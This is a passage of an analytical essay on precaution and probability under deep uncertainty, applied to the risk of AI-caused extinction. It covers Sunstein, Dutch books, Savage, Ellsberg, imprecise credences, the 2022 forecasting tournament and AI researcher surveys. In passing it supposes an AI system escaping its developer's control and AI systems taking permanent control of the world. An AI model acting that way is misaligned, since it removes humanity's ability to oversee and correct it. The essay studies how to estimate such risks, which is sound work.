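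Maximin is harder to justify for AI, because the possible gains and losses are both enormous. Sunstein thinks the rule makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following the rule doesn't require giving up a great deal. Unrestricted AI development clearly has the much worse worst case if extinction is a credible result of it. But a complete halt doesn't meet the other two conditions if AI would bring the large gains in health, safety and wealth that Sunstein expects. He warns regulators to consider best cases too, since some "may promise miracles", and notes that a precaution can create uncertain dangers of its own.

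The weight this warning deserves depends on which gains a precaution would remove. Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes "choice engines", AI tools that could make people considerably better off by helping them overcome biases and a lack of information when they buy things. Those benefits would count against a ban on all AI but hardly against a limit on the few most powerful systems, because a choice engine probably doesn't need such a system. Developing a miracle cure might require one, so a government considering such a limit has to ask which gains depend on the systems it would restrict.

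Sunstein finds some support for a middle course in experiments on distributive justice. When researchers asked people to choose a rule for distributing goods, most preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum, over both the highest possible average and Rawls's rule of favouring the worst off. By analogy, a society might pursue the gains from AI as long as the chance of extinction stayed below some limit. An official can check whether people have a decent income, but enforcing a limit on the chance of extinction would require a reliable estimate of that chance, which nobody has.

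### Waiting for better information

The probabilities may become clearer with time. Sunstein observes that people often begin in ignorance, without knowing what kinds of harm are possible. They may later learn what the possible harms are, and later still how likely they are. Circular A-4 is the US government's guidance to agencies on weighing costs and benefits. The version that applied until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but added that delay has its own costs. In principle an agency could compare those costs with the value of what it would learn by waiting, but the comparison often requires the very information it lacks.

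Better forecasting tools might shorten the wait, but Sunstein's recent work gives little reason to expect AI to supply them. In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) argues that AI is better than people at many judgements but can't always predict accurately and never will. Revolutions and hit songs are among the things it can't foresee, according to Harvard Law School's account of a talk he gave on the book. In 2024, he had already used a catchy song by an unknown artist as an example of unreliable probabilities, because a song's success depends on social influences that nobody can predict. An AI catastrophe would also depend on how people, including those in rival companies and governments, respond to one another. If Sunstein is right about songs, even excellent forecasting systems may leave a wide range of plausible probabilities for catastrophe.

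Some governments will have to decide before the range of probabilities narrows. Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he names AI among his examples. If we end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it", which is surprising given how often he warns about lost benefits. But he calls the measures reasonable, not obligatory, and says that decision theory cannot specify the judgement that the hardest cases require. His argument therefore supports the view that a government could restrict AI without being irrational, but it does not show that a government would be mistaken to decline.

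## Bets and urns: the Bayesian reply that a probability always exists

Sunstein asks rhetorically on what basis a Bayesian could assign a probability to horrific harm from AI. Many Bayesians would answer that a probability is a degree of belief, which people reveal through their choices. On this view, anyone who has to decide about AI already has a probability of catastrophe, even if they have never stated it. A precautionary rule reserved for harms without probabilities would then never apply.

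### Sure losses

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that we measure belief by betting, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed a similar theory independently. Suppose you would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and would sell the same ticket for anything above that. Your credence in rain is then 30%.

These prices have to be consistent with one another, or a bookmaker can profit from you whatever happens. Suppose you would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if Labour wins an election for $40, a similar ticket on the Conservatives for $30, and a ticket that pays $100 if either party wins for $80. A bookmaker buys the two single-party tickets from you for $70 and sells you the combined ticket for $80, so you start $10 down. If Labour or the Conservatives win, you collect $100 on the combined ticket and pay out $100 on one of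 the others. If a third party wins, no ticket pays out, so you lose $10 in every case. If you had valued the combined ticket at less than $70, the bookmaker could have made the opposite trades and still profited.

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch Book. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek sets out the theorem that anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to one. He adds that the argument also needs the converse theorem, that prices obeying those laws never expose anyone to a Dutch Book. If everyone were open to sure losses, the threat of them would be no reason to obey the laws of probability. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955.

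The argument is about consistency, so it doesn't determine which number to adopt. Someone who gives extinction a probability of 0.01% and survival 99.99% is as safe from the bookmaker as someone who gives each 50%. The argument also assumes that you have a price for every claim at which you would buy or sell a bet on it. If you decline to name a price for the Labour ticket, the bookmaker can't exploit you. As Hájek notes, you could also name inconsistent prices and then turn down the bets when you see that together they guarantee a loss.

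### Savage's theorem and the attack on maximin

Savage's theorem, from 1954, starts from preferences between actions instead of prices. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), summarises four of the assumptions about a rational person:

- She can rank any two actions, or is indifferent between them, and her rankings are consistent with one another.
- If two actions have the same result in some circumstance, that shared result makes no difference to which she prefers. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*.
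- She never chooses an action that is worse than another in some circumstances and better in none.
- The event on which she would rather stake a prize doesn't depend on how big the prize is.

The sure-thing principle applies, for example, to a choice between two job offers that would both fall through if the economy collapsed. What you would do in a collapse shouldn't affect which offer you take, because you would be in the same position whichever you had accepted.

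With a few more technical assumptions, Savage proved that such a person chooses as though she assigned a single probability to each event and a single utility to each outcome, and always took the action with the highest expected utility. This is remarkable because he did not assume that she had any numbers in mind. But the first assumption is very demanding. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can't say which of two unfamiliar gambles she prefers and isn't indifferent between them.

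Friedman applied this conclusion to economics and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, writing "I do not believe it is valid" in a passage that Sunstein quotes. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley called the distinction "sterile". They held that nobody ever knows the true objective probability of anything, so we are always in what Knight called uncertainty and must always use degrees of belief.

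If that is right, maximin is hard to defend, because its defenders recommend it for cases without probabilities. Harsanyi's 1975 critique of Rawls described a New Yorker who can have a dull, badly paid job at home or a much better one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should stay at home, however small the chance of a crash, and by the same reasoning nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi also argued that following maximin behind Rawls's veil of ignorance amounts to treating it as certain, or nearly so, that you will end up worst off. He could see no justification for a probability that high.

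The Chicago example, like Musgrave's, involves known probabilities, so defenders of narrowed precaution can accept the conclusion drawn from it. Harsanyi's point about implied probabilities is harder for them to answer. If every choice implies a probability, a person who bans a technology to avoid the worst case has still assigned that case a very high probability, without defending it.

### Ellsberg's urn

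Ellsberg doubted that every choice implies a probability. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You first choose between betting on red and betting on black. Then, as a separate choice, you bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
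| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people Ellsberg asked preferred betting on red to betting on black, and on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both choices seem sensible, because red has a known one-in-three chance of winning and "black or yellow" has a known two-in-three chance, whereas the chances for the other two bets depend on the unknown mixture.

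No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Call the probabilities of the three colours *r*, *b* and *y*. If a person maximises expected utility and prefers red to black, then *r* > *b*. If she also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. Changing how much she values $100 doesn't help, because every bet has the same prize. Her choices break the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, and within each pair that payment is the same.

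Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, followed Savage's axioms. Others broke them and, after thinking it over, wanted to keep breaking them. Savage was one of these when Ellsberg last tested him, though Ellsberg admitted that he had been reluctant to test him again. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes the behaviour as ubiquitous in the real world. So Friedman's claim that we may treat people as though they assigned a probability to every event is false of many people, although this doesn't settle whether they are irrational.

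Ellsberg used *ambiguity* for the quality of information that makes people behave this way. Ambiguity is high when information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and he listed wide differences between people's expectations as one sign of it. He also proposed a rule for acting under ambiguity. You form a best estimate of the probabilities, but you also keep a range of others that you can't confidently rule out. You then score each action by a weighted average of its expected payoff on the best estimate and its expected payoff on the worst estimate in the range. The weight on the best estimate is your confidence in it. For a prize worth 6 units, with equal numbers of black and yellow balls as the best estimate, the scores are:

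| Bet | Best estimate | Worst in range | Score, confidence 1/4 | Score, confidence 3/4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| On red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| On red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| On black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rule reproduces the common choices, and the preference weakens as confidence grows. It is much less extreme than maximin, which Ellsberg thought would ignore probability judgements that people have evidence for.

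To apply this to AI with invented figures, suppose an official's best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 3%, she can't rule out anything from 0.1% to 20%, and her confidence in the 3% is one quarter. When she evaluates unrestricted development, she gives catastrophe a weight of 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 20%, or about 16%. That would justify far more expensive precautions than 3% would. But most of the 16% comes from the top of her range. If her range had extended to 50%, the weight would have been about 38%. People who disagree about AI would probably also disagree about where that range should end.

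The rule doesn't always favour precaution either. Ellsberg noted that it tends to favour familiar actions over new ones, even when the familiar ones are quite dangerous, because people understand the familiar risks better. The risks of unrestricted AI development are poorly understood, but so are those of a worldwide halt enforced by rival governments, and an official who follows the rule must be pessimistic about both.

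### Two prices instead of one

De Finetti required a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. In 1961 the British statistician Cedric Smith allowed the buying and selling prices to differ. For a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, you might be willing to pay up to $53 but unwilling to sell for less than $73, and prefer not to trade at any price in between. Your *lower probability* is then 53% and your *upper probability* 73%. The range between them represents your credence, which is called an *imprecise probability*.

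De Finetti and Savage objected to this in 1962 with an example that Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, restate in euros. You can buy any of 200 tickets. A hundred of them pay €100 if an event happens and cost €1, €2 and so on up to €100. The other hundred have the same prices but pay €100 if the event doesn't happen. Someone with a single credence of 63% in the event buys the 63 cheapest tickets on it and the 37 cheapest against it. She spends €2,719 and gains €3,581 if the event happens and €981 if it doesn't. Someone with a range from 53% to 73%, who buys only the tickets that are worth their price at every probability in the range, buys 53 on the event and 27 against it. He gains €3,491 if the event happens and €891 if it doesn't, €90 less than she does in either case.

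He loses out because he looks at each ticket separately. Her ten extra tickets on the event cost €54 to €63 each, and her ten extra tickets against it cost €28 to €37 each. Together they cost €910 and are certain to pay €1,000. Nobody needs a precise credence to see that this is a bargain. Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the example for much the same reason. It relies on a short-sighted way of choosing, and they think nobody with imprecise probabilities has to choose that way.

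De Finetti and Savage also thought that there is an exact opinion behind the range, and that a person with two prices hasn't worked it out. Similarly, if we know only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle, we can put limits on its area, but the triangle still has an exact area.

Defenders of imprecise probability think the evidence is often too weak to support a precise figure. Elga (2010) rejects this view in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but illustrates it with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems that no amount of reflection or computing power would make 54% a better estimate than 18% of the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. A range such as 10% to 80% looks like the honest response. The evidence about AI extinction may be of this kind, with some of it clearly relevant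 but none of it pointing to a particular figure.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that perfectly rational people would nevertheless have single, "sharp" credences. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if the claim is true and win $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: you win $15 if the claim is true and lose $10 if it is false.

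Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so if you care only about money you shouldn't refuse both. With a single credence you never would, because Bet A is worth taking if your credence is below 60%, Bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one of those conditions. But if your credence is the whole range from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good on some probabilities in the range and bad on others. It seems you may then refuse A and, since nothing has changed, refuse B as well.

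Elga considers several rules that would prevent this and finds fault with each. You could bet according to the midpoint of your range, 45%, but then you would have to pay up to exactly $45 for a $100 ticket, which is as suspiciously precise as a credence of 45%. You could let your range shrink to fit whatever you have just done, but then putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident of rain. Or you could treat Bet B as compulsory once you have refused Bet A. Elga replies that if you care only about money, having refused A can't matter, because you stand to win or lose the same amounts on B as if nobody had offered you A.

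Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The most damaging reply is Elga's own concession, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument does not defeat one rule he had dismissed. Under this rule, you choose the option whose lowest expected value, across all the probabilities in your range, is highest. If you foresee your next choice, you see that after refusing A you would refuse B too and end with nothing, while after accepting A you would accept B and end with $5, so you accept both.

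This cautious rule is related to maximin, so the concession matters for precaution. However, Elga notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. That would be awkward in a rule for regulating AI, where much of the point of early precautions is to learn more.

Even if Elga is completely right, his argument helps the Bayesian less than it might seem. He says explicitly that his conclusion allows more than one sharp credence to be rational on the same evidence. One minister could then have a credence of 0.5% in AI extinction and another 15%, and both could be rational. Each would have a probability, but Elga's argument wouldn't help a government decide which figure to use.

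### A bet nobody can collect

Extinction is an especially bad subject for a bet. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless even to people who are sure it will, because nobody will be left to spend the money. A ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives is worth $100, less a small discount for the delay, because if humanity dies out the buyer won't be there to miss what she paid. If we read these prices as credences, everyone is certain of survival. The prices are consistent, so no bookmaker can exploit them, but they don't measure what anyone believes.

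Hájek lists several other cases in which a betting price and a credence differ, such as when nobody could verify the claim or when making the bet has side effects. A Bayesian can accept all this. According to Vicig and Seidenfeld, de Finetti and Savage used the betting scheme to define what an idealised person believes, and did not take it literally. We might still find out what someone believes about extinction in some other way.

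One way to bet on extinction is to pay the pessimist first. A sceptic gives her $100 today, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if people still exist. Suppose she would normally borrow at 5% a year, so she values $100 now as much as about $163 in ten years. If she thinks there is a 9% chance of extinction by then, she should be willing to promise about $179, since she expects to repay it only 91% of the time. But someone who is sure of survival and normally borrows at 6% would promise the same amount. An error of one percentage point in her normal rate could therefore hide a 9% chance of extinction, and few people know their own rate that precisely.

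We could also infer subjective probabilities from what people will give up for safety. Sunstein agrees that we can do this with regulators' decisions, including decisions about AI. But the calculation needs a value for what is at stake. If a government spends $1 billion on a measure that is certain to prevent extinction, and values survival at $1 trillion, it is acting as though the chance of extinction is at least 0.1%. If it values survival at $1,000 trillion, the same spending implies a chance of at least one in a million.

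A simpler method is to ask for comparisons. Is extinction by 2100 more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red? What if 10 are red? Someone who answers consistently will arrive at a number, or at least a range, without betting any money. But this also means she loses nothing by answering carelessly or exaggerating to influence policy. We could add real bets on events that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, but we would still have to take her word for how likely those events are to lead to extinction.

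So people can have credences about extinction, and we can find out roughly what they are. But the threat of a sure loss, which was supposed to make everyone have credences, carries little weight here. Someone who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%, and I can't do better" need not worry that a bookmaker will lock them into a loss.

### Having a credence and acting on it

Elster accepts the Bayesian argument up to this point. His political scientist could name consistent prices for bets on Norway in the year 3000. But Elster wrote that although it is always possible to elicit subjective probabilities, "we should not conclude that one ought ...".

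Sunstein makes the same point with his two Labradors. An observer could infer subjective probabilities from their decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but that doesn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty. Likewise, a person who has to pick a ball from an urn of blue and green balls can do so without knowing the proportion, but the fact that she picks one is no evidence of the actual mixture.

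The dogs example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that inferring a probability from behaviour settles what to do. It is a weaker argument for Sunstein's conclusion that uncertainty exists because *objective* probabilities are sometimes missing. De Finetti thought that objective probabilities were always missing, even for coins. On that view AI extinction isn't special, and a rule triggered by the lack of an objective probability would apply to everything. A coin toss does differ from a forecast about the year 3000 in how much evidence supports the credence. Elster's objection therefore concerns the reliability of the credence, and unreliability is enough to meet Gardiner's uncertainty condition.

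The Bayesian reply to this version is that your credence should already reflect any distrust you have of an estimate. In Carter and Peterson's example of a doubtful cancer estimate, the overall probability already included the chance of harm if the estimate was wrong, so any further discount would count the same doubt twice. Ellsberg imagined an exasperated defender of Savage making this complaint and telling the doubter to stop "whining about how little you really know".

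The Bayesian reply has some merit. A Bayesian can also explain much of what seems different about an unreliable credence. Suppose you know that half the balls in one urn are red, while for a second urn you think every proportion of red is equally likely. Your credence in drawing red is 50% for both. If you draw a red ball from each urn and put it back, your credence that the next ball will be red stays at 50% for the first urn but rises to about 67% for the second. Unreliable credences move further when evidence arrives, which gives a Bayesian good reason to put resources into gathering evidence and to avoid irreversible steps until it arrives. That reason is enough to justify many of the precautions people want for AI.

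Even when a decision can't wait, Ellsberg's doubter has a reply. He would bet pennies on his best guess, but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how badly things might go if the guess is wrong, and he doesn't see why that is unreasonable. He has already judged as well as he can which outcome is more likely, and is now deciding how much to rely on that judgement.

The Bayesian's remaining argument, from Harsanyi, is that any choice implies some weighting of the outcomes. This is true of a single decision. By the break-even calculation, if a precaution would certainly prevent a catastrophe and costs 1% of the loss, anyone who refuses it acts as though the chance of catastrophe is 1% or less, even if they decline to name a number. But the weighting that fits one decision may not fit the next. A person whose credence in black is 1/3, and who follows Ellsberg's rule with a confidence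 of one quarter, acts as though black has a weight of 1/12 when she bets on it and 7/12 when she bets against it.

The precautionary official can reasonably lean towards the worse end of her range of probabilities when she doesn't trust her best guess. No theorem shows that this is a mistake unless she accepts Savage's axioms. But her decision implies a weight for the catastrophe, and other people are entitled to ask her to work out that weight and defend it.

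### Caution with known probabilities

All this assumes that precaution needs a gap in our knowledge of the probabilities, but the philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that it has a better foundation in *risk avoidance*, which means giving extra attention to worse outcomes even when we can assign sharp probabilities. She distinguishes this from *ambiguity aversion*, which means deciding pessimistically when we can't. Either could support a precautionary principle, and either can come in a moderate form that considers more than the worst case. Buchak thinks risk avoidance better identifies the ethical facts that people who favour precaution should care about.

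*Risk-weighted utility* makes the idea exact. For a gamble with one good and one bad outcome, ordinary expected utility starts from the value of the bad outcome and adds the improvement the good one would bring, multiplied by the probability of the good outcome. A risk-avoidant person multiplies the improvement by something smaller, such as the square of that probability. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the chance of avoiding it is 97%. The square of 0.97 is about 0.941, so the disaster gets the remaining weight of about 5.9%.

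Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the disaster and would cost 5% of what the disaster would destroy. If the probability of disaster is 3%, someone who maximises expected utility would refuse the precaution, while the risk-avoidant person would accept it. Better forecasting wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they agree about how likely and how bad the disaster is and differ only about how much a good chance of doing well makes up for a small chance of ruin.

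Squaring has a modest effect on rare disasters, because it roughly doubles small probabilities. A chance of one in a million becomes about two in a million, which is still far from maximin. A more cautious person could use the tenth power, which would count the 3% chance as about 26%. Anyone who uses this method has to defend their choice of power, and people who accept Savage's axioms will reject every power except the first, since the others conflict with the sure-thing principle.

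Risk avoidance lets a government justify more precaution than expected utility would, without claiming that the probability of AI catastrophe is unknowable. The government still has to estimate that probability. With the squared weighting, an estimate of 0.1% counts as about 0.2% and an estimate of 10% counts as 19%, so two officials with those estimates still differ by a factor of about 95, compared with 100 before the weighting.

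## The forecasting tournament and the surveys of AI researchers

Real estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity differ about as much as the two imaginary officials' estimates do. The best known come from a 2022 forecasting tournament and from surveys of AI researchers.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-run questions about geopolitics and economics. The rest were experts, about 30 of them in AI and the others in fields such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who predict the near future well have distinctive views about the distant future.

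According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, participants went through four stages, working in teams and revising their forecasts and reasons. The institute gave prizes for good written rationales. It defined a *catastrophe* as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and *extinction* as the human population falling below 5,000.

Neither definition covers a world in which AI systems take permanent control and most people survive. Some teams also argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. So someone who expected AI to end human civilisation could give extinction a very low probability without contradicting themselves.

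Ordinary forecasting tournaments reward accuracy once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run events are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, the institute therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants scored best if their predictions were closest to the others' forecasts.

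The idea is that if you can't see other people's answers and you expect them to think carefully, the best way to predict them is to work out the right answer yourself. Researchers tried the method on forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it did as well as ordinary scoring. But it works only if people have no easier way to guess what others will say. People forecasting AI extinction may have had one, because the background material listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%.

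The median forecasts were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030, about eight for extinction by 2100, and less than six for catastrophe by 2100. The smaller gap for catastrophe fits the suggestion that a usable range of probabilities might exist for smaller disasters even if there is none for extinction, although the gap is still large.

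Medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the quartiles for extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was only 1%, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph. The experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile, so the dispute isn't only between experts and superforecasters.

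Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of the 163 people who forecast extinction from AI gave it a probability of exactly 0. Taken literally, that means they would pay nothing to prevent it and no evidence could change their minds, because updating a probability of zero by Bayes's rule always gives zero. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with.

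If a probability is a degree of belief, these forecasts make it hard to claim that no probability of extinction from AI exists. Over 160 people gave one, and most kept it through months of argument. This wouldn't persuade Elster, who had already conceded that people can be brought to name a number. Nor would it persuade anyone who thinks a probability has to come from counted cases, since the tournament added no cases to count.

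### Months of argument

Participants had about four months to persuade others, and the institute offered money for doing so. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. According to the tournament's own report, quoted in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

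The reciprocal scores might also help decide between the two sides. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates themselves. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, the low estimates deserve more weight.

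But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know what their friends think. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

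The institute then ran a smaller, more intense version in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes them as a mix of generalist forecasters and domain experts, some "concerned" about the danger and others sceptical. Because the institute chose them for their disagreement, their views don't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general. The exchange changed the participants' views only a little.

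Events may not settle the matter soon either. In the main tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future but disagreed strongly about the dangers it was supposed to foreshadow. If both sides expect the same thing to happen by 2030, seeing it happen won't show which is right about 2100. Sunstein advises keeping options open until better information arrives, but waiting is worth less if that information won't settle much.

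The institute traced many of the disagreements among the 22 participants to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation, since the participants had spent weeks hearing them.

The evidence here supports the claim that no agreed probability exists better than it supports the other two. People can often reach agreement by fixing their definitions and sharing what they know, but these participants did both and still disagreed. Yet in the main tournament the two groups largely agreed on where to direct new effort. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

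### The surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times, and its 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a question from that survey in which the group asked how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

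The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. An official who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would average their answers and use 16.2%. If she used the median instead, her figure would be the same whether the most worried researchers had said 20% or 90%. So she has to decide how to combine the answers even when she relies on a single question from a single survey.

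The survey's question includes permanent disempowerment, unlike the tournament's definition of extinction, and it sets no deadline. The researchers' 5% and the tournament experts' 3% are answers to different questions, so they are less close than they look.

AI Impacts also varied the question's wording, and one version set a limit of a hundred years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the mean for that version as 14.4%, a little below the mean without a limit, as one would expect.

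*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers in the survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of such an outcome, or that most don't, by choosing which question to cite.

Wording had a far larger effect on the public. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one form of the question and one in 15 million with another. The forms gave different example probabilities, and people answered one in percentages and the other in odds. Since the typical answer changed by a factor of 750,000, many of these people probably had no particular degree of belief before they were asked. This gives some support to the claim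 that no probability exists, at least for people who have never thought about the matter. The claim is less plausible for forecasters who defended the same figure for months.

The respondents may not represent AI researchers as a whole either. Only 17% of those invited answered the 2022 survey, and critics suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to reply, which would raise the estimates. The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* illustrates how much self-selection could raise them. Audience members answered much the same question before the event, and their mean estimate was 50.5%. An email survey surely selects less strongly than a public event on existential risk, but nobody knows how much less.

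Some evidence also suggests that researchers' views about AI's future are unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares the 2023 survey with the one from a year earlier. The median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047. Their date for the full automation of labour became 48 years earlier, moving to 2116, but that was still 69 years after they expected machines to be better at everything. RAND attributes part of that delay to the time it takes to put a technology to use. Even so, most respondents probably hadn't worked out how the two dates fit together.

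### More recent figures

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The surveys of 2022 and 2023 are almost as old. Both record what people thought before several years of rapid progress, so we shouldn't read them as current opinion.

More recent results point to greater concern, but they are hard to compare with the old ones. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. That is an opinion about policy, and we can't convert it into a probability. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 1% might favour a slowdown because she thinks it would do little harm, while another who puts it at 10% might oppose one because he thinks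 it would let a less careful developer take the lead.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10%, if developers and governments add no further safeguards. The tournament experts' estimate of 0.35% by 2030 is far lower, but it was for a much larger catastrophe, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths. The MIT report's threshold is more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough series of cyberattacks could meet it without killing anyone.

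Individual researchers have also given high figures for extinction itself. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The median forecast from the tournament's AI experts in 2022 was 1.1% by 2050. We can't infer that experts' estimates have risen tenfold, because some experts were already well above the median in 2022, and people with alarming views are more likely to make the news.

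### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters did so more. Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition problems, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and QuALITY, which tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The groups gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

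| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How much this should raise our trust in the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, giving about 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But they were far from independent, because the same improvements in language models led to all four. If we treat them as one surprise and compare the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, the factor is only about 2.5. The right factor is presumably somewhere in between, though the experts also forecast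 badly.

Across all the resolved questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have expected faster progress in general, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture.

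Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but not accurate enough to beat the trend rule. This is some reason to prefer a group's median to any one person's estimate. The reason is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because there is no trend to extend and the members of a group may share the same mistake.

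The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. A government therefore can't choose between 0.38% and 3% by checking who did better on the questions that have resolved. Even a much longer record might reveal little about skill at predicting very rare events.

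The mistakes about AI progress are still relevant to the extinction forecasts, because the chance of extinction depends partly on how soon very capable AI arrives. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts.

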